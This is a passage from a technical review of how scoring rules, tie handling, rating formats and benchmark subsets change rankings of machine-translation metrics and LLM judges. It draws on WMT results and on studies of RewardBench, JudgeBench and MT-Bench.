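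The source-only sentinel can't distinguish a good translation from a bad one, but it can learn which sentences are hard to translate. In 2023, this was enough to do well on one of WMT's measures, the Pearson correlation between metric scores and human ratings over all translations together. For Chinese–English data, the table compares this correlation with the average of the correlations calculated separately for each source sentence. Metrics whose results don't differ significantly share a rank.

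| Metric | All translations together | Within each source |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained) | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14) |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted GPT-4) | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) |
| COMET (trained) | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) |

When only translations of the same source are compared, the sentinel falls to the bottom and GEMBA-MQM rises from seventh to first. Perrella and colleagues conclude that comparing translations of different sources favours metrics trained to mimic human ratings, which may have learned the same shortcuts as the sentinel. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlate more strongly with those of the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with the human ratings (0.650). It also almost never scores a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many such translations perfect or nearly so. The researchers acknowledge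 that similar training data and design probably account for some of the resemblance to the sentinel. Still, no sensible measure should rank a metric without access to the translation above COMET.

Comparing only translations of the same source has a drawback too, because it doesn't test whether a metric's score shows that a translation is good in absolute terms. That matters if someone uses the score to decide whether to publish the translation.

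### How calibration favours fine-grained scores

To test tie calibration, Perrella and colleagues added random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe. The noise was too small to change the order of any two different scores. The noisy copies contain no new information about quality, so they should not rank higher than the originals, but they ranked much higher when the test data had few human ties. With no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM would have come second and the original second to last.

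A simple calculation explains why. Of the pairs on which a metric ties, let q be the share that people tied too. Keeping the ties gets a share q right. Breaking them at random gets all of those pairs wrong but half of the others right, a share of (1 − q)/2. Breaking ties is therefore more accurate whenever q is below one third. Calibration can widen a margin but can't split equal scores, so it can't break the original metric's ties. With the noisy metric, it can keep the ties or, with a margin near zero, break them, and it uses whichever option scores higher on the test data.

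The share of human ties in WMT's test sets has ranged from 15% to 53%, so the advantage varies from year to year. Perrella and colleagues varied this share by removing pairs and found that the best margin for trained metrics kept changing as the share did. For GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, the best margin stayed at zero until human ties reached 39% of pairs.

Choosing the margin on separate data didn't make the comparison fair either. When that data had a different share of ties from the test data, the margins no longer suited the test data, and the fine-grained metrics did worse relative to the others. Perrella and colleagues still think separate data is the better option, because then no metric's margin is tuned on the exact data that decides its rank. As a more promising approach, they suggest fixing a margin in advance, based on what a difference in a metric's score means.

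### Soft Pairwise Accuracy

WMT also tests whether metrics rank whole translation systems correctly, usually by averaging the scores of each system's translations. Exact ties are very rare here, but cut-offs have still been a problem. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) describe how WMT used Spearman's correlation until 2013, then Pearson's, and then pairwise accuracy from 2021. Spearman's correlation penalises swapping two nearly equal systems as much as swapping two very different ones. Pearson's accounts for the size of differences, but one unusually bad system can dominate it. Pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do, limits the effect of outliers but, like Spearman's, ignores the size of differences.

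Their alternative, Soft Pairwise Accuracy (SPA), measures how confident people and the metric are that one system is better. For systems i and j, they repeatedly shuffle which system produced which of the two translations of each sentence, and count how often the shuffled scores favour i by at least as much as the real ones. This gives a p-value that is close to 0 if i is clearly better, close to 1 if j is clearly better, and about 0.5 if they are level. With N systems, p^h for people and p^m for the metric,

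SPA = the average over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of 1 − |p^h − p^m|

Ordinary pairwise accuracy is the same formula with every p-value rounded to 0 or 1.

| People's p-value | Metric's p-value | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, neither the human judgments nor the metric clearly separates the systems, but pairwise accuracy scores this as a complete failure. A few different test sentences could have made it a complete success. Thompson and colleagues therefore regard pairwise accuracy as SPA with noise added by rounding, much as a median split adds noise to a correlation. If they are right, switching to SPA should keep the metrics in roughly the same order but make real differences between them easier to detect.

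On six WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023, SPA gave similar scores to pairwise accuracy, but on average 31% more differences between metrics were statistically significant. On English–German in 2022, the number rose from 108 to 163 out of 210. Rounding had also created ties between metrics. The 14 translation systems in that dataset form 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy could take only 92 values, and the 21 metrics had only 11 distinct scores among them. SPA gave each metric a different score. It was also more stable when the researchers removed some of the systems or sentences.

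None of this proves that SPA ranks the metrics more accurately, since nobody knows their true ranking. Adding sentences to the test set would also reduce the difference between the two measures, because p-values for comparisons between systems that really differ move towards 0 or 1. The case for SPA is therefore strongest for small test sets. WMT made it the official measure for ranking systems in 2024.

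### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) criticize tie-aware accuracy, which Deutsch had helped introduce, for ignoring the size of differences. Suppose people score three translations 100, 99 and 20. One metric gives them 99, 100 and 20, and another gives them 100, 20 and 99. Both metrics order two of the three pairs correctly, although the first metric's mistake is trivial and the second ranks a terrible translation above a near-perfect one.

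They propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). It takes the score differences between every pair of translations of the same source, pools them across sources and calculates the Pearson correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones. For the two metrics in the example, PDP is almost 1 and −0.48.

On the 2024 English–German data, the sentinel that sees only the translation ranked sixth of 26 under tie-aware accuracy and sixteenth under PDP. The researchers also evaluated new human ratings as if they came from metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, tie-aware accuracy ranked two sets of these ratings fifth and eighth, behind several metrics, while PDP ranked them first and second. A measure of agreement with people should probably place human ratings higher than tie-aware accuracy did. But PDP is a Pearson correlation, so a single extreme score lowers it much more than it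 lowers tie-aware accuracy.

In 2025, WMT kept SPA for systems and calibrated accuracy within each source for single translations, rather than switching to PDP (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system ranking with ordinary pairwise accuracy, the scores hardly changed, but SPA separated the metrics into 20 significantly different groups, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

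Prompted language models did far better at ranking systems than at ranking single translations. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs, with the rank of each metric's group in brackets.

| Metric | Systems (SPA) | Single translations (calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| YiSi-1 (similarity to a reference) | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
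| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) |

Lavie and colleagues say that these surprising results need further analysis, and suggest that harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages may have contributed. Ties probably contributed too. The source-only sentinel ties on every pair, so its score of 0.193 is the share of pairs that people tied. A metric that picked a winner at random for every pair would be right on half of the rest and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scores lower than that even though it ranks systems so well, probably because it gives many translations the same score. Calibration can't remove these ties, but averaging over a whole test set removes most of them.

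WMT (2026) planned to rank metrics by their correlation with human scores from 0 to 100, both for single translations and for systems, but its task description listed the exact measures as still to be announced. The human raters now see three translations of a passage at once. WMT also added a task in which metrics classify each translation as error-free or not. It scores these answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels.

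Metrics that give scores also enter this task by default, so WMT has each participant choose a cutoff and specify whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts as error-free. This rule avoids the ambiguity of an instruction like "split at the median". Because participants choose their own cutoffs, the results reflect the quality of those choices as well as the quality of the metrics. That is reasonable for a task about deciding what can be published without a human check.

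### What carries over to AI judges

The one-third rule for breaking ties comes from simple counting, so it applies to any benchmark that scores first answer, second answer and tie as three classes. The noise test is just as easy to apply to other benchmarks, because anyone with a judge's scores can add tiny random numbers to them and evaluate the judge again without rerunning it. If the judge's rank changes a lot, the leaderboard partly reflects how finely each judge's scores are spaced.

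Tie calibration is already used outside translation. VideoReward used essentially the same method when it chose the cutoffs that gave each video judge its best result, and this has the same weakness when most pairs are ties. A useful check is to score a constant judge, which gives every pair the same verdict. If it scores almost as well as the real judges, the benchmark is weak evidence of their quality.

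Sentinels are also worth copying, but the right one depends on the benchmark. A judge that sees only the prompt can do well if the benchmark correlates ratings across many prompts, because some prompts get worse answers than others. It can't do better than chance when both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, as in MT-Bench or JudgeBench. For those benchmarks, a judge that sees the answers but not the prompt would be more informative, since it could still succeed by using their length or style.

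SPA only makes sense if the judges' task is to rank systems and people have rated many outputs from each system. It would suit MT-Bench, where six chatbots form only 15 pairs, so ordinary pairwise accuracy can take only 16 values. It has no obvious use on RewardBench, where judges don't have to rank the models that wrote the responses.

Other findings depend more on translation itself. Two translations without errors are equally good in a fairly clear sense, and such pairs become more common as translation systems improve. When people rate two chatbot answers as tied, the meaning is more ambiguous, so a judge deserves less credit for matching them. WMT has also had around 15 to 20 translations of each source in recent years, whereas many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. With two responses, a rank correlation within each prompt can only be 1, −1 or undefined.

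The advantage of trained metrics may also be unusually large at WMT, because developers train them on ratings from its earlier contests. A reward model could benefit in the same way if its training data resembles the benchmark, but the translation results don't show by how much.

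## Experiments that change the form of the rating

Most of the conversions so far cut, pair or count existing verdicts in a new way, so anyone with the stored scores can repeat the calculation. Other experiments change the question that people or judges answer. If people may choose two labels instead of one, or a judge compares two answers instead of rating each alone, the verdicts themselves can change, and no scoring rule applied to the old verdicts will reproduce the result.

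### One label or every label that fits

Some items have more than one reasonable rating. A joke about a politician may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because a single rater may think that both labels fit. The usual format, forced choice, makes that rater pick one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every label that could reasonably apply.

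Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it is clearly harmless, and 30% think either label fits, but everyone must choose one label. If the last group picks at random, 55% of the answers are "toxic". If they always pick "harmless", only 40% are. The majority label changes even though the raters' views of the comment stay the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets (all the labels each rater thinks fit) can't be worked out from these forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several labels fit, for example to choose "maybe".

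The table shows four ways of merging the ratings of this comment, assuming that the undecided raters pick at random.

| Raters give | Merging rule | Result | Suitable measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Most common label | Toxic | Exact match, kappa |
| One label | Share choosing each label | Toxic 0.55, harmless 0.45 | Distance between the two distributions |
| A response set | Share including each label | Toxic 0.70, harmless 0.60 | Mean squared error |
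| A response set | Labels that at least half included | Both | Agreement between sets of labels |

The second row shows the split but not the reason for it, since raters who are all certain but disagree with each other could also produce 55% and 45%.

Forced choice can make a worse judge look better. Suppose a test has 40 clearly toxic comments, 40 clearly harmless ones and 20 that could be either, and people call those 20 harmless when they have to choose. Judge A gives the same response sets as people but calls the 20 toxic when it has to choose, so its exact match is 80%. Judge B calls the 20 harmless but gets 10 of the clear comments wrong, so its exact match is 90%. If a moderator who wants to remove anything that might be toxic asked both judges for response sets, Judge A would remove exactly the comments that people would, while Judge B would still be wrong about 10.

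Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factuality and relevance. In the worst case, the judge selected by forced choice performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. The rating format can therefore affect which judge is selected, not just the scores judges receive.

An earlier version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, with eight judges, gives an example of the rank reversal that leads to such a choice. On toxicity ratings of online comments, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, although its consistency with human decisions was 30% worse than Mistral Small's. The README for the paper's code reports a smaller reversal with a different judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which is the best judge but ranks fourth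 under forced choice.

The ranking by response sets may also depend on an assumption. The sample code has a parameter for reconstructing response sets, which suggests that the researchers estimated at least some of the human response sets from forced choices. The README recommends collecting about 100 ratings in both formats for this reconstruction. It also argues that response sets collected hastily are good enough for ranking judges, because the human raters' errors affect every judge.

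### Three prompts and four scales

Experiments can also change the question put to the judges while keeping the human ratings the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Each model rated every sentence in 12 ways, combining three prompts, from a minimal instruction to detailed guidelines with many examples, with four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). The reference label for each sentence was the average of about 10 human ratings for sentiment and 15 for toxicity, all from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the judges' scores to that scale. They ranked the models by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but also works for numerical ratings.

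Five models came first in at least one of the 12 sentiment rankings, and six came first in at least one of the toxicity rankings. GLM-5.3 was first in four of the toxicity rankings and as low as ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged about 2.2 places, compared with about 2.9 if each ranking were a random shuffle of the ten models.

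These rank reversals hardly matter to someone choosing a judge for sentiment. Alpha averaged 0.96 with all three prompts, and scores on a typical sentence were only 0.37 points from the human average. With models this close, some of the changes in rank are probably due to chance.

Toxicity scores depended more on the scale. On the scale from −3 to 3, they were too high by 0.31 points on average, probably because 0 looks like "neutral" but is the middle of the scale. If a judge gives a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3, that score converts to a 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". Changing only the scale moved a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points, but by at most 0.29 points when comparing just the other three scales.

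The two finer scales also gave smaller errors than the two coarser ones (0.44 points versus 0.55). Part of the difference is probably because an average of 10 or 15 human ratings usually falls between whole numbers, so a judge that can only answer in whole numbers will be slightly off.

The clearest reversal is in a separate task with yes-or-no verdicts. The judges saw 600 hard questions, each with the correct answer and a response from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether the response was right. The table shows how accurate five of the ten judges were when given the shortest and longest prompts, with their ranks among all ten in brackets.

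| Judge | Shortest prompt | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.1% (1) | 93.7% (9) |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% (2) | 97.6% (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.4% (3) | 93.5% (10) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.1% (4) | 97.6% (1) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.7% (10) | 94.7% (8) |

Someone who chose DeepSeek for its results with the short prompt and then used the long one would have one of the least accurate judges. Across 1,200 verdicts per prompt, the number of correct responses that DeepSeek rejected rose from about 4 to 54. But it may have been applying a stricter standard rather than simply becoming less accurate, because under the long prompt judges must reject a response if its reasoning contains a critical error, even when the final answer matches. The reference labels can't be used to tell which happened, because they come partly from the judges. For 553 of the 600 items, the label is the verdict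 given by at least 90% of the combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, so a judge that is stricter than the rest counts as wrong.

### Turning scores into choices

Researchers can get pairwise verdicts from a judge that rates answers one at a time by subtracting one of its existing scores from the other. They can also show the judge both answers and ask which is better, which produces new verdicts.

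Reference labels usually go through the first kind of conversion, because the human raters are no longer available. BayesJudge, for example, converts SummEval's ratings into pairs, and 14.69% of those pairs are ties. If "tie" stays as a third class, a judge that never answers "tie" can score at most 85.3%. Removing the ties raises that limit to 100%. The conversion changes the maximum possible score, but the share of ties alone doesn't show that the ranking of judges changes.

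Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both formats on the task of picking the best response. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each, all from Llama models. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and the response with the highest score won, with ties broken at random. Each response also had a reference score between 0 and 1. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random picking that the judge achieves:

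recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks)

Each term is the average reference score of the picked responses. If random picks average 0.70, the best possible picks average 0.90 and the judge's picks average 0.75, recovery is 25%.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both responses the same score in 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt.

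### Correlation within a prompt

Ties are only part of the explanation. The overall correlation also rises when a judge's scores reflect which prompts tend to get good responses, but this doesn't help the judge choose between responses to the same prompt. A small example shows how much the overall correlation can differ from accuracy in those choices.

| Prompt | Response | Reference score | Judge's score |
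|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all four responses is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse response for both prompts. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores after subtracting each one's average for each prompt. Here the differences from the average are +0.05 and −0.05 for the reference and −0.05 and +0.05 for the judge, so the within-prompt correlation is −1.

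In Landesberg's main test it was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is therefore the sum of a part from between prompts and a part from within them, and the second is

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

Only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling apart responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which is also why the source-only sentinel in machine translation did well.

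This shows that the overall correlation can be very misleading about how useful a judge is, but not that using it to choose a judge leads to the wrong choice. Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
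| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the five in the same order as recovery does. The within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third, so it predicts the ranking slightly less well in this small group, although it better explains why recovery is low.

### When asking for a choice helps

Landesberg then tested whether comparing responses directly would recover the information lost in ties. A separate audit used 7,000 pairs of responses, so the judge had to pick the better of two instead of the best of four. GPT-5 either rated each response alone or saw both and answered A, B or tie.

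| Format | Judge ties | Accuracy with half credit for ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 rated items separately, it gave tied ratings to 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When asked to compare these pairs directly, it chose one item 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its choices were right. It evidently had preferences that its coarse ratings did not capture.

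In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately bad. These easy pairs raise the recovery figures somewhat, but they can't explain the gap between pointwise and pairwise. Both figures equal twice the half-credit accuracy minus one, so every pair counts about equally. Even if both formats got all the easy pairs right, removing them would leave recovery at roughly 15% for pointwise and 58% for pairwise. The audit therefore shows a large change in one judge's score, but it doesn't compare rankings of judges.

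The benefit did not appear in a stricter test with four responses. When GPT-4.1-mini judged all six pairs for each of 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% when it rated the four responses separately. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, recovery was 68.6% with pairs and 79.8% with separate ratings. The pairwise format also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the two set-ups are hardly comparable, since GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% in the main test. An exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts found the opposite: recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% when the researcher combined pairwise verdicts. However, almost none of those prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. It remains unclear whether pairwise judging is better for choosing among four responses.

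### The mean of a judge's scores

Researchers can also break a judge's ties without asking it a new question. The judge normally outputs its most likely score, the mode. Researchers can instead take the mean of its probability distribution over scores, as in the IsoVRBench test of video judges. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The mode is 7 for both, so they tie. The means are 7.4 and 6.2, so A wins.

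*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's rating distribution with its mode on RewardBench and MT-Bench, using four judges, all now old. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties counted as half correct, and almost all of the improvement in pointwise scoring comes from breaking them. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and comparing its means gave the right answer on 72% of those. Scoring those pairs at 72% instead of 50% adds 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0 (from 84.0% to 88.0%). For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

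Switching from the mode to the mean changed the judges' scores but did not reverse the order of any two judges in the 12 set-ups for which Wang and colleagues report overall results. These set-ups cover both benchmarks and three rating formats, with and without asking the judge to explain its verdict first.

Changing the format does. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench using the mean, when the judges gave no explanation first.

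| Judge | Rates each response alone | Rates both in one prompt | Says which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 68.6% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 59.1% |

Prometheus is 3 points ahead of Mistral when the judges rate responses separately and 10 points behind when they pick the better of two. GPT-4o's lead over Llama grows from 9 points to 22 with the same change. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two responses takes a more capable model, which would explain why GPT-4o improves while the smaller judges get worse.

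Asking for an explanation first changes the order again, with Prometheus scoring 69.7% and Mistral 63.9% when they name the better response. But when Llama rates responses one at a time, explaining first lowers its accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to reasoning committing the model to one score and narrowing the distribution, so the mean captures less information.

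## The same judges across benchmarks and selected subsets

Changing either the prompt or the set of items can reorder a ranking of judges. Researchers usually change the items by switching to another benchmark or keeping only part of one. A random subset adds only chance error, but a deliberately chosen set of items can favour particular judges no matter how large it is.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

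Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges with a single pairwise prompt on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. The table shows the kappas of eight of these judges, with their ranks among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
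| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Llama 3.3 70B falls furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows 15.) Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks.

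In Norman and colleagues' results, the rankings of judges on JudgeBench and RewardBench largely agree, with a Spearman's rho of 0.89. The MT-Bench ranking agrees less with the other two, with a rho of 0.50 for JudgeBench and 0.51 for RewardBench. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings of judges don't transfer from one benchmark to another.

Part of the reason is that the MT-Bench scores are so close together, with the judges from 5th to 15th place all within 3 points of kappa. The standard error of one kappa would be about 1.4 points if the 2,391 comparisons were independent, but it is larger because they come from only 80 questions. If Llama's kappa were two standard errors lower, Llama would rank about 14th instead of 5th. On JudgeBench the standard error is about 5 points, but the judges are also much further apart, so raising Llama's score by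 two standard errors would move it only from 20th to 16th. Llama's good rank on MT-Bench could therefore easily be luck, but its poor result on JudgeBench is unlikely to be.

The fall probably also reflects a real weakness. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% of Llama's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, which suggests it was often guessing on the harder pairs.

These comparisons don't measure the effect of a conversion, because the three benchmarks have different questions, response writers and kinds of label, and only MT-Bench lets people declare a tie. A judge can be good at predicting which answer people like and bad at checking a proof, in which case both of its ranks are correct. The models' reasoning settings may also affect their ranks. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in most of the models that have it, but their configuration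 table lists no such restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7. These two gain 6 and 12 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, where step-by-step reasoning should help most. But Kimi K2.5 also gains two places with its reasoning switched off, so the settings can't fully explain the changes in rank.

### How much of the kappa gap comes from ties

The gap of 34 to 41 points between exact match and kappa on MT-Bench probably arises because exact match doesn't correct for chance agreement and leaves out pairs that people rated as ties. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributes.

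If the three classes of label are equally common, as Norman and colleagues suggest, chance agreement is one third for any judge, whatever mix of verdicts it gives. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.849 would then give a kappa of

(0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77

but the reported kappa is 0.511. Working backwards from that figure, Gemini's agreement over all three classes must be

0.333 + 0.667 × 0.511 = 0.67

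Bringing the tied pairs back therefore lowers Gemini's agreement by about 17 points, from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance then removes another 16. In this order, leaving out ties explains about half of the gap. If the correction for chance comes first, it removes only 7 or 8 points and the ties account for the other 26, so half is a cautious estimate of the ties' share.

The same reasoning explains why Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 6th by exact match and 13th by kappa. If chance agreement is one third for every judge, correcting for it can't change their order on the same pairs, so the order can only change because the two measures cover different pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 picks the human winner slightly more often than Llama 3.3 70B (84.3% against 84.1%), but its implied agreement over all three classes is lower (63% against 64%), evidently because it does worse on the pairs that people tied.

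Norman and colleagues also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement and so widen the gap. In fact, when both measures cover the same pairs, the gap is

(1 − p_o) × p_e/(1 − p_e)

With two equally common classes, this is the judge's error rate, and with three it is half the error rate. The formula fits some of the RewardBench results well. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gets 5.6% of the pairs wrong there, and its gap is 5.8 points.

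The JudgeBench figures are harder to reconcile, even though JudgeBench has no human ties. Gemini has a higher exact match than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 to 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 to 0.875). If both measures covered the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 0.77 for Gemini and 0.65 for Opus. It should be similar for the two judges, because they face the same labels and almost always match them. The most likely explanation is that exact match also skips pairs on which the judge declared a tie or gave no usable answer. All four figures would fit if this happened on about 5% of the pairs for Gemini and 2% for Opus. The order of the top two judges on JudgeBench would then depend on a tie rule that the paper doesn't mention.

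### Every right answer in first place

According to Norman and colleagues, RewardBench's standard loader for prompted judges always shows the chosen response first, so every reference label is "first answer". If a judge picks the first answer on 94% of the pairs, its observed agreement is 0.94. Chance agreement is also 0.94 (1 × 0.94 + 0 × 0.06), so the judge's kappa is zero, as it is for every other judge, however good.

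For this reason, Norman and colleagues expected kappas of at most 0.05 on RewardBench. They then randomized the order for each pair, as the benchmark's official script does, and got kappas from 0.616 to 0.898.

The problem is easy to miss because exact match still gives plausible scores. With the fixed order, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. On MT-Bench, with each pair shown in both orders, Qwen 3 8B's share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 points from an even split, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.2 points from it. A fixed order would therefore distort Qwen's score far more than Gemini's, raising or lowering it depending on which position Qwen favours. Reward models that score each response separately aren't affected.

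### Leaving out a category

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested reusable instructions that tell a judge how to compare responses. Because their judges had to pick the single best of four responses, the researchers left out RewardBench 2's Ties domain, where questions have several right answers. This reduced the benchmark from 1,865 items to 1,763.

Ties makes up only 5% of the items but a sixth of the official score's weight. Malik and colleagues published domain scores for 21 leading models, so the averages can be recalculated without Ties. The table shows six of the models, with ranks among the 21 in brackets.

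| Model | Ties score | Official average | Average without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 (1) | 84.7 (1) |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 90.6 | 80.5 (3) | 78.5 (5) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 78.4 (6) | 79.5 (3) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 88.3 | 76.1 (11) | 73.6 (16) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 75.5 (13) | 77.1 (7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 (14) | 77.0 (8, tied) |

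Leaving out Ties gives a cleaner comparison than the one across three benchmarks, because every other score stays the same. The top two judges keep their places, but the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model overtakes six others, including a reward model more than ten times its size. Neither ranking is wrong, since someone who wants a judge to pick the best of several answers has little reason to care about the Ties domain, while someone training a chatbot might. But a score without Ties can't go in the same table as official scores.

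Yue and colleagues also set aside 100 items from each remaining domain for writing the instructions. This left only 60 items for testing whether judges check precise instructions, and those 60 still count for a fifth of the average. If a judge gets 40% of them right, the standard error of that score is about 6 points.

### One half of JudgeBench

JudgeBench has two sets of answer pairs, 350 from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tan and colleagues published results for five judges on each set, and the last column below averages each judge's two results, weighted by set size.

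| Judge | GPT-4o's answers | Claude's answers | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% | 32.7% |

As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 8 points higher than GPT-4o on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, 9 points lower on pairs written by Claude, and the same on both sets together. The main cause is the selection rule, which makes the pairs hardest for the model that wrote them. The sets also contain different proportions of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions, but this explains very little. Reweighting Claude's results on GPT-4o's answers to match the other set's mix lowers its score by half a point.

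The other three judges stay in the same order on both sets, so one set is enough to compare judges that didn't write the answers. Norman and colleagues used 350 JudgeBench pairs, the same number as in the GPT-4o set. If they used that set, GPT-4o fell from 8th on MT-Bench to 18th on JudgeBench partly because of how JudgeBench was built. Yue and colleagues merged the two sets, which spreads the disadvantage across two models but doesn't remove it.

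### Wrong labels in fact-checking data

Wrong reference labels lower the scores of good judges, but they don't necessarily change the ranking. Suppose each pair has one right answer and a share e of the labels are wrong at random. A judge with a true accuracy of a then appears to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

Measured accuracy rises with a whenever e is below one half. Random errors therefore multiply the gap between two judges by 1 − 2e but leave the better judge ahead on average. Reversing that order requires errors that favour the worse judge.

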